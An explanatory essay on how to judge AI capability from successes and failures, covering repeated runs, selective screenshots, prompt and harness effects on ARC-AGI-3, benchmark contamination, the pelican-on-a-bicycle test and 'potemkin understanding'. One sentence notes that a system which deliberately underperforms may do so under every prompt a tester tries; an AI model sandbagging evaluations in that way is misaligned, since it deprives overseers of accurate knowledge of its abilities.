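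Some testers try to avoid repeated runs by setting the temperature to 0. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes what the test measures. If the answer is a single token, a model that is right 70% of the time at the normal temperature would be right every time at 0, hiding how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. In his example, the variance between questions also triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

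Published comparisons often don't account for these points. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for analysing evaluations, notes that scores from two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### The failures people share

Most people saw the car wash question in screenshots, which aren't a random sample of answers either. If 10,000 people ask a model a question it gets wrong 1% of the time, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer. If they all post it and nobody posts a right answer, everyone else sees 100 failures and no successes. A model that fails 50% of the time would produce about the same number of screenshots with only 200 testers.

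The picture is still distorted if some people post successes. If half the people who see a failure post it, but only 1 in 200 of those who see a success do, the 10,000 trials produce about 50 posts of each kind. The model would appear to fail half the time, fifty times its real failure rate. Selective sharing can also make a system look better than it is, as when an enthusiast posts the one impressive answer out of twenty.

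Screenshots of a failure show that it happens, but to know how often, somebody has to count the successes too. Opper counted every answer to the car wash question and found that 80% were wrong, so selective sharing was not the main explanation for the many screenshots of wrong answers.

Rare failures are hard to find for anyone testing alone. If a model fails 1% of the time, a tester who asks ten times has a 90% chance of seeing only right answers. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* concludes that the STAR instructions produce "perfect accuracy", based on 100 right answers in a row from Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a model that fails 1% of the time would still have a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without a mistake.

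A simple rule gives the limit. If the failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, a tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 100 runs the limit is 3%. (The exact interval gives 3.6%, because it allows 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.)

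Whether 3% is low enough depends on how often people use the system. A product that answers a million requests a day with a 1% failure rate would give 10,000 wrong answers a day. To support a claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 requests, its developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, on requests like those its users send.

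## Why a failure does not show that a system is unable

Repeating a question measures how often a system succeeds under one set of conditions. In Jo's first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question in all 20 runs with no system prompt, so the 95% interval for its pass rate ran from 0% to 17%. A thousand more runs would have narrowed that interval, but they would not have shown that the same model usually gets the question right when its instructions make it write down the task first.

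People noticed this problem early with GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that users directed by giving it text to continue. In a blog post that July, *GPT-3* (2020), a user argued that a failed task proves only that the prompt didn't work. The user had the model write story openings from four slightly different prompts, five times each, to show how much their quality depended on the wording.

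Bowman (2023) argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that a model often fails at a task and then succeeds once somebody rewords the request. A single success might be luck, but with a suitable prompt the model often does well across many instances of the task. For example, telling models to "think step by step" let them solve whole categories of maths problems that they otherwise failed.

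A failed prompt doesn't show that a system lacks an ability, because a better prompt may reveal it. According to Bowman, GPT-3 had been widely available for several months before people discovered that it could reason step by step. Until then, a tester could have accurately reported every known attempt at a problem requiring such reasoning and still been wrong about what the model could do.

Bowman still thinks that some repeated failures under good-faith testing, such as those with negation, pointed to real weaknesses in the models of the time. He also treats a failure that disappears when the tester rewords the prompt as evidence that developers can't reliably get models to follow instructions. That is a real fault for users, even if the model could do the task with a better prompt.

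### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965), distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might miss a forgery because he is distracted or the room is dark, but he still has the skill.

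The philosophers Harding and Sharadin complain that people evaluating AI models regularly ignore this distinction, and they credit Firestone with a similar point in 2020. For a language model, the equivalent of the lighting includes the prompt, the sampling method and the way software divides text into tokens. They cite a 2023 study in which changing only the division into tokens significantly improved models' results on a set of abstract puzzles.

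The comparison is less helpful when it is unclear what counts as bad lighting. A lamp makes a vase easier to see without teaching anyone about Ming porcelain, but the STAR framework in Jo's experiments might be more like a lamp or a hint from a colleague.

### How much a failure counts

A failure is strong evidence of inability only if a capable system would rarely fail the same test. Let P be the tester's initial probability that the system is able, and m the probability that an able system would fail this test anyway. If an unable system always fails, then after one failure

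P(able | failure) = mP / (mP + 1 − P).

Suppose the tester starts at 50%.

| Chance that an able system fails the test (m) | Probability that the system is able, after a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 5% | 5% |

The tester in the first row has learned almost nothing. A second failure with the same prompt may add little, because whatever interfered the first time is probably still there. To make a failure more informative, the tester has to lower m by giving an able system a better chance to succeed.

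### What Jo's studies add

Jo's two studies together cover nine combinations of model and instructions. The intervals below are exact binomial intervals calculated from Jo's counts.

| Model | Instructions | "Drive" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Expert role | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |
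| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 62% to 97% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR, facts and background | 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and STAR | 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR in a long prompt, first profile | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR in a long prompt, second profile | 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |

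Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the 33 models for which Wunderlich thought the right answer wasn't accessible. Opper had tested it without a system prompt, so its ten failures match the first row of the table. But the fourth row contradicts Wunderlich's conclusion.

Jo found that the expert role made the model write longer answers, raising the typical response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, but none of the answers were right.

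The difference between 6 right answers with the facts about the user and 17 with STAR is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The later gains are less certain. Jo attributes 10 percentage points to adding the facts to STAR, and another 5 to adding the background information. But if two equally good conditions had three failures between them, all three would fall in the same condition 23% of the time. Jo also ran the condition with 19 right answers about six days after the others.

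In about 70% of the failures, the model treated the question as one about distance. In about 20%, it added other reasons for walking, such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, the model stated the key fact, that the car had to be at the car wash, but still recommended walking. One of these replies read, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive".

STAR may also have made mistakes harder to correct. Without STAR, the model nearly always corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed. With STAR, it failed four times across two conditions and corrected itself in only two of those cases. Jo suggests that the model finds it harder to abandon a complete, structured argument for walking, but four failures are too few to tell.

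The second study began with a bug in InterviewMate. On 7 March 2026 the product gave a wrong answer that it had loaded from storage instead of generating. It had treated "should i walk or drive" as a match for "tell me about yourself" because both are 22 characters long. Someone testing it from outside could easily have blamed the model. After Jo fixed this and three other bugs, however, the model itself did answer "walk".

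*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* also revises the story behind the first study. Jo now thinks InterviewMate's original answer of "drive" probably came from the persona in one user's profile, and says the answer wasn't reproducible.

### Concluding before reasoning

Jo blames the failures with the long prompt on instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. InterviewMate's prompt had more than 60 lines, compared with ten in the first study. Its instructions also included playing a job candidate and keeping most answers to 30 to 60 words.

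The main evidence for this is the reply that opened with "Short answer: Walk." Jo describes the model as already committed at that point. But the same reply ended with "Drive your car to the wash," so the opening didn't stop the model from reversing itself, although a user who read only the first line would have got the wrong advice. Jo also produced this reply in a separate manual test, not in one of the 40 scored runs with the long prompt.

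The order of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Both long-prompt conditions included the instruction to lead with specifics, but one produced no right answers and the other produced six (p = 0.02). They differed only in the job candidate's profile. Jo suggests that one profile may have drawn the model further into its role as an interviewee. A more direct test would remove "Lead with specifics" and leave everything else unchanged, or, as Jo proposes for future work, move the STAR instructions to another part of the prompt.

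Jo also never ran Sonnet 4.6 without STAR. The newer model might have answered correctly anyway, so its 100 right answers don't show how much STAR helped. Both papers are small preprints by one author, on one question and one family of models. They are weak evidence for a general theory of prompting, but they show that a model can fail every time under one prompt and usually succeed under another.

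### Ways to get a better performance

*Elicitation* means trying to get the best performance a system can give. Changing the instructions is usually the easiest method. A tester can also include a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). These can show the model what kind of answer the tester wants, which helps when the model has the skill but has misread the task.

More thinking time can help with problems that need several steps. The tester can ask the model to reason before answering or, on many current models, choose a higher reasoning setting. Tools help by doing some of the work for the model. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write a short program and get the exact answer.

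Another method is to collect several answers and keep the most common one. Whether this helps depends on how often the model is already right. Suppose a tester takes the majority of 11 independent answers to a question with two options. A model that is right 85% of the time, like Sonnet 4.5 with STAR, would be right 99.7% of the time with voting. Sonnet 4.5 with only the facts about the user was right 30% of the time, and voting would lower that to 8%. If the tester can recognise a right answer, picking the best attempt is more useful than voting.

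Further training is the most powerful method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Developers can train a model on demonstrations of a task, or reward it for doing the task well. If a handful of examples is enough to turn constant failure into success, the model probably had most of the skill already. If it takes thousands, the model may have learned something new, so its success is much weaker evidence of what it could do before training.

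Some of the largest recent effects come from changing the harness, the software around the model, while keeping the model and the task the same.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games. The score compares a player's efficiency with a human baseline, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the player solved half the games.

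ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, which looked like almost complete inability. When OpenAI examined a later model's attempts, it found that the official harness was part of the problem. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness deleted its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

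OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, a method called compaction. The model also produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an obvious interest in a higher score, and it recommends its own programming interface for getting one.

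ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested both approaches itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports its scores on games that aren't fully public. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
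|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's lower scores therefore don't show that it couldn't work out the games. According to ARC Prize, the second harness preserved the model's own work and added no information about the games. When the model solved the same game with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the runs with the Provider Adapter were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

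The figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings, each the best result for its harness. The comparison also changes two features at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction. And it doesn't show that other models would gain as much.

It does not make the Standard scores wrong either. ARC Prize uses that harness to compare models from different developers under the same simple conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The 62.7% is relevant to whether Astra can manage its own notes, and the 99.9% to how well it plays with the memory features its developer built for it.

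*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far ahead of Sol's 7.8%.

The earlier models' near-zero scores probably reflected some real weakness as well as the effects of the harness. Even with both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored above 60% on the non-public ones with the less helpful harness.

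The row with no reasoning is strange because, on the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with reasoning off as on the low setting. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the model may have put more of its thinking into visible notes, which the harness kept. The result shows that turning up a setting doesn't always improve performance.

### When the help supplies the answer

Someone defending a model that fails a task can always say that another prompt might work. If every kind of help is allowed, no number of failures can count against the model, so the claim that it can do the task is impossible to test.

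It also becomes too easy to satisfy. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but without adding the numbers. They also imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including a proof or a working program, but nobody would say that it can do mathematics.

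A system prompt stating that the car has to be at the car wash would remove the only difficulty in the question. Real prompts can give away the answer less obviously. STAR doesn't mention cars, but it tells the model to identify the task, which may be the step it was failing to take. The results show that Sonnet 4.5 could connect the task with the car once it had that structure, but not that it could have come up with the structure itself.

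A useful check is to give the model the same help with a question that has a different right answer. For example, walking is fine if the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. If a prompt makes the model recommend driving there too, it has only made the model more likely to say "drive". Jo didn't run this check, though the Task lines about the car suggest that STAR did more than that.

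When a model uses tools, it is similarly unclear how much of the result to credit to the model. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers didn't have a code interpreter. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, an inexperienced programmer might use a model to write malware that the model couldn't create alone.

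### A conditional account of capability

According to Harding and Sharadin, most AI researchers implicitly assume that a model is able to do something if there are some conditions in which it does it reliably. This definition correctly counts the vase expert in the dark room as able, but it also wrongly counts the model that was told to output 57. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model is able to do a task if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", meaning that the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They take no position on whether models have intentions.

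They propose a test of whether a model is trying to do a task, using only its behaviour. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told to output 57 fails the first part, and one told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

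To evaluate a model on this account, researchers first decide what counts as success, choose a test for whether the model is trying, and prepare many questions. They then run the questions under several sets of conditions and discard any output that fails the test. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. Otherwise, they conclude that it lacks the capability.

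A researcher following the procedure can therefore conclude that a system is unable, but only because the procedure stops after several sets of conditions. Under the definition, a system is unable only if no suitable conditions exist. A researcher who tried Sonnet 4.5 only with the expert role and the facts about the user would have followed the steps and wrongly concluded that it couldn't answer the car wash question.

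Discarding outputs can also be too generous. *The Model Says Walk* found that models' answers depended on distance in much the same way for the car wash as for a coffee shop. One could say that such a model is only "trying" to judge whether the distance is walkable. The evaluation would then exclude its wrong answers, even though people criticised exactly this failure to notice what the trip is for.

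Philosophers have described a version of this problem in people. Someone may have such a horror of red sweets that they cannot bring themselves to reach for one. They would succeed if they tried to take one, yet they seem unable to. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, calls this kind of case the Lehrer-Chisholm objection and examines why it is so powerful. A model that never tries in the required sense would meet the condition "it succeeds whenever it tries" without ever succeeding. Harding and Sharadin partly answer this by warning against claims about a capability when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

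They also accept that the test for trying has limits. It can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as understanding a text and exploiting patterns in its words. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the second part of the test can't be used. Behaviour alone may not show which explanation is best, so researchers may have to look inside the model.

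The account is still useful for judging help, because it gives a reason to reject the "57" prompt but accept better lighting, regardless of how much the prompt improved the score.

### When to stop looking

No search can cover every possible prompt, tool and kind of training. Bowman wrote in 2023 that no known procedure could rule out surprises like GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning. But most claims that a system is unable to do something don't cover every prompt, tool and kind of training, so a shorter search is enough to test them.

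Harding and Sharadin suggest starting with the conditions in which people will use the system. Someone using a commercial chatbot can change the prompt but usually not the system prompt or the harness. To find out whether such users can get a correct answer, a tester can keep everything else fixed and try prompts that these users might write. If all of the prompts fail, the tester can reasonably say that the product can't do the task for them, even if an engineer could get the underlying model to do it.

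Suppose a tester collects 30 prompts at random from the product's users, runs each once, and none works. By the rule of three, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such attempts would succeed. This bound doesn't cover prompts that users wouldn't write, which might include STAR.

A claim about the model itself needs more effort, and how much depends on how serious a mistake would be. A few sensible prompts and a higher reasoning setting may be enough to judge whether a chatbot can plan errands. For a dangerous ability, Harding and Sharadin note that a single success under any conditions may be a concern. A tester who wants to rule out such an ability should therefore search for it at least as hard as someone who wanted to misuse the model.

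If a tester has been changing only one thing, stopping when improvements become small can give a misleading result. On the Standard harness, moving from the extra high setting to the maximum raised Astra's score by only 3.4 points, which made it look close to its limit, but changing the harness added another 35.9. It is safer to try every kind of help that the claim covers before spending the rest of the budget on one of them.

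Reading the failed attempts also helps. OpenAI found the missing reasoning by looking at how its model played, and Jo found the 22-character bug by tracing where a wrong answer came from. If the failures point to something the tester could fix, it is too early to conclude that the model lacks the ability. These rules work less well for a system that underperforms deliberately, because it may do so under every prompt the tester tries.

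The tester should set the permitted help, the number of attempts and the scoring rule before starting, to avoid testing until they get the result they want. Anyone who disagrees with a negative result can then try a kind of help that the tester left out.

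## Why a success does not show that a system is able in general

An AI system that gets a question right has shown that it can produce that answer at least once under those conditions. People usually conclude more, taking a good drawing as a sign that a model understands space, or a good exam result as a sign that it knows the subject. Whether they are right depends on how easily a system without the wider ability could also have succeeded.

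With P again as the tester's initial probability that the system is able, let s be the chance that an able system passes the test and g the chance that an unable one passes anyway. After one success

P(able | success) = sP / (sP + g(1 − P)).

Suppose P is 50% and s is 90%. If g is 5%, a success raises the probability to 95%. If g is 50%, as it is for a system that guesses between "walk" and "drive", a success raises it only to 64%. If g is 90%, the probability stays at 50%.

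### Demonstrations that somebody chose

In 2023 Microsoft had GPT-4 draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing figures in code, and cited the drawing as evidence of spatial reasoning in its paper on the model. The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* notes that GPT-4 had learned only from text at the time. It could still work out roughly where to put the parts without having seen a picture of a unicorn.

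A single good drawing doesn't show how often the model can produce one. Suppose one system draws a good unicorn in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, and a viewer initially thinks each is equally likely to have made the drawing. If the drawing is good and came from a single attempt, there is a 90% chance that the better system made it. But if the demonstrator made 20 attempts and showed the best, the weaker system would have produced at least one good drawing 88% of the time, so the probability drops to 53%. The viewer can't tell from the picture how many attempts were made. Demonstrators can also try many tasks and show only those that went well.

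In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) warn against "excessive reliance on single examples". They think an example can illustrate a phenomenon or start a closer investigation, but that evaluators should vary the tasks, prompts and scenarios before crediting a model with an ability.

In one test, a model reads a story in which a character moves an object while another character is away, then predicts where the absent character believes the object is. One group of researchers claimed that language models had mastered such tasks. Another group added simple controls, such as telling the absent character where the object had gone, and the models' performance fell below chance. Newer models may do better, but the method is still useful because it changes a fact that should affect the answer.

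A single example can be enough to settle a narrow claim. If someone says that no model trained only on text could draw a recognisable unicorn, one genuine drawing by such a model refutes that, however many attempts it took.

### The pelican on a bicycle

Testers can make a success more informative by inventing a task that the model is unlikely to have seen. In October 2024 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format that describes shapes in text, so a language model can write it. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) writes that he was fairly sure no such SVG files existed for the models to have learned from. One early attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet consisted of two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval on top for the bird's body.

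The test became famous, which weakened Willison's reason for choosing it. Models could now learn from the pelicans he had published. This is an example of *contamination*, the presence of a test's questions or answers in what a model trained on or can look up. A developer might also deliberately train a model on the task to impress Willison's readers.

Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replies that a lab that trained for this test would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and much worse results would reveal the cheating. He adds that the best models' pelicans still looked awful in November 2025, and that Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had denied optimising for SVG art. An employee's denial is weak evidence, but anyone can run the test with other animals.

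### A thousand drawings

*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) made that comparison in July. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, including Willison's. Among the others were an otter on a skateboard and a whale on a unicycle. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, drew every combination three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense.

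Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles. The famous combination of a pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd out of 48. This doesn't rule out special training, because it may be so hard to draw that even a model with extra practice would do better with a cat on a boat.

To account for differences in difficulty between the 48 combinations, Castillo fitted a regression with a term for each model and a term for each combination. He then added three terms per model, for its pelicans, its bicycles and its pelicans on bicycles. A positive value means the model did better in that category than its general skill and the other models' results would predict.

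Only one of these 21 extra terms was statistically significant at the 5% level, and it showed Gemini 3.5 Flash scoring 0.27 points higher than expected on bicycles. Chance would produce about one such result in 21 tests, and this one is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. For the exact combination, the largest boost was 0.35 points for GLM-5.2, which could also be chance (p = 0.12).

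All 21 of Castillo's pelicans on bicycles faced right, a pattern some people had taken as a sign that the models were reproducing a memorised scene. But 81% of all the bicycle drawings and 78% of all the pelicans also faced right. The direction isn't fixed either, since in September Claude Fable 5.1, at its lowest reasoning setting, drew Willison a pelican riding to the left.

Castillo's results make crude cheating by any one of these developers unlikely. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because the uncertainty on the extra terms averages about 0.6 points either way and he didn't check how consistent the judging model was. The regression also compares each model with the average of the seven. If all seven developers had trained on Willison's prompt to the same extent, the term for that combination would have absorbed the improvement, and the combination's low rank would be the only evidence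 against such training.

Castillo himself objects that a developer might train a model on SVG drawing in general, or on animals riding vehicles. This would raise the scores across the whole grid, so neither his test nor Willison's would reveal it. He reports that Google does such training openly.

A model trained in this way really can draw, but its drawing becomes a poorer guide to its other abilities. The test appealed to people partly because, in 2025, models that drew better pelicans also tended to be better at other tasks. Willison (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* that this connection no longer seems as strong. He now learns most from comparing models within one family, or one model at several reasoning settings. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, thinks models have nearly reached the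 top of the test.

### Answers that a system can look up

A model with a search tool can look up a famous question while answering it. Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away* describes a poll in which six models had to choose between walking to the car wash and taking the car. All six chose the car. Sonar Pro, a model from the search company Perplexity, gave the right reason, then mentioned "the AI car wash test", listed the usual mistakes and named two models that pass it.

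That answer is good for someone with a dirty car, but it doesn't show whether Sonar Pro could have solved the problem without finding a discussion of it.

The other five answers don't mention the test. Claude Opus 4.6 called the distance "a red herring designed to make you think walking is the sensible choice". Its answer fits two explanations: it might have learned about this question in training, or just recognised a trick question.

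Contamination also makes improvement over time hard to interpret. DeepSeek R1 answered correctly after an update, but Horrocks does not claim that DeepSeek fixed the fault in response to the question going viral. R1 described the prompt as a kind of riddle both before and after the update. The gift-card version of the question would expose a model that had learned only the answer "drive".

### Right answers for wrong reasons

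In Opper's original test in February, two Perplexity models, Sonar and Sonar Pro, answered "drive" on the first try for reasons unrelated to washing a car. Wunderlich reports that they cited studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency and argued that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because the walker has to replace the burned calories with food, which takes energy to produce.

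Both answers were correct, but the reasons matter if the tester wants to predict what the models will do next. The argument about calories applies just as well to a 50-metre trip for coffee.

Over the next ten runs Sonar produced the same essay every time but concluded "walk". Sonar Pro still chose "drive" in four of its ten runs, again because of emissions. Since Sonar's essay came with opposite answers, the essay can't have determined which answer it gave. A model's explanation, even a sensible one, may therefore not show how it reached its answer.

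The explanation a system gives is still worth reading. A system that guesses will often answer "drive", but it will less often mention that the car has to be at the car wash. The explanation can also reveal a mistake behind a correct answer. In Opper's later poll, GPT-5.4 gave the right reason for taking the car, then added that walking could make sense at a self-service wash "where you did not need the vehicle", although the car has to be there too.

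The same problem can affect a score based on thousands of questions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, either by deleting an important phrase or by replacing some words. In the definition of an ontology, for example, they changed "terms" to "relation" and "knowledge" to "aspects".

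Most of the models were very good at spotting the false definitions, but they also rejected many of the correct ones, sometimes making up faults in them. Their success on the false definitions therefore doesn't show expert knowledge by itself. A model that called every definition wrong would score 100% on the false ones and 0% on the true ones. Opus 4.6 had the opposite tendency, and often accepted a definition after noticing a problem with it.

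Some of these rejections may be defensible, because an official definition can seem incomplete without its context. A program generated the false versions, so a few may still be acceptable definitions. Even so, the study shows why a test needs some questions where the easy answer is wrong.

### Exams written for people

A teacher who asks a student one good question can learn how the student would answer many others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of all the possible ways, and do so consistently. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the misunderstanding with very few questions.

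The paper defines an *interpretation* as a function f that takes any text relevant to a concept and returns 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of examples, S, with the following property:

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose everyone holds one of three ideas about haikus. Some correctly expect lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some expect 5, 8 and 5, and some accept any poem with three lines. One poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then a keystone, because only people with the correct idea will reject it.

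A language model may misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would. For example, a model that rejects every poem would pass a test containing no haikus, though it couldn't recognise a single one. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin understanding* for cases where a model correctly answers the keystone questions, which would be enough to show that a person understands a concept, but misinterprets the concept elsewhere. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

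Exam scores are still informative. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on further questions drawn in the same way. But the score is less reliable evidence of how well the model will do on other tasks that use the same knowledge, which are usually what people care about.

### Correct definitions, wrong uses

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as a sign that a model understood the concept. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts by recognising examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones.

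| Task, after a correct definition | Reported failure score | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it recognised that the word didn't fit.

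*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes three main objections: students also memorise definitions they can't apply, the study didn't test any people on its tasks for comparison, and the researchers doubled the error rates, which makes the results look worse.

The last objection is only partly right, because the post halves all three scores but the researchers doubled only one of them, the error rate for recognising examples. They did this so that guessing between two options would give a score of 1. The post also accepts that people probably wouldn't fail as often as the models, even at the halved rates.

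The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no person would give certain combinations of right and wrong answers, but they support this mainly with examples. Under their strict definition, a single mistake makes an interpretation incorrect, but people who understand a concept also make occasional mistakes with it.

To test whether a definition alone was too easy a keystone, the researchers also required a model to classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could classify ten more. The extra requirement improved the results only modestly, so memorised definitions don't fully explain the problem.

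Another of their tests doesn't compare models with people. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with rates ranging from roughly 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Reasoning models such as o3-mini did better, which suggests that part of the problem was answering without reasoning first. Some contradictions may also be random slips in one of the two answers.

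### What newer models do

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports similar checks on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to produce a valid example of a concept and then judge it, and 0.67 when the example had to be invalid. The midpoint is 0.78, the same as the 2025 average when converted to this scale. The two studies used different concepts and mostly different models, so the comparison doesn't rule out progress, but it gives little sign of any.

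In one of the new checks, a model had to deliberately write a right answer with a bad explanation and later judge what it had written. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 0.90, while GPT-5's was −0.05, no better than chance.

Consistent answers don't show that a model understands a concept, because a model with a firm misconception would also answer consistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig found some evidence of this in medical cases where doctors had confirmed models' mistakes. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of those mistakes.

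These checks don't measure how often newer models define a concept correctly and then misuse it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, describes a similar "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct algorithm but makes errors when it carries out the steps. It cites studies from 2024 and 2025 for this. The survey adds that the model can avoid these errors by having a program run the algorithm, so the gap may matter less in a product with a code tool.

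Questionnaires designed for people can fail in a related way when given to AI models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that gave a standard personality questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't form the five groups of traits found in people. The questionnaire could still score well on a common check of internal consistency.

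Researchers can look for connections between abilities in models without assuming they are the same as in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses what can be inferred from a good result at the International Mathematical Olympiad about a model's mathematical ability. Researchers could collect many models' scores on several mathematics tests and see whether models that do well on one also do well on the others. These scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of different skills. Researchers would also have to allow for features such as a model's size, which can raise its scores on almost everything.

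### Uneven ability

In people, some abilities tend to go together, so one can serve as a sign of another. Mahowald and colleagues think this is why fluent writing makes a model seem intelligent. But even in people, language and reasoning don't always go together. Some patients who lost almost all their language after a stroke can still play chess and do arithmetic.

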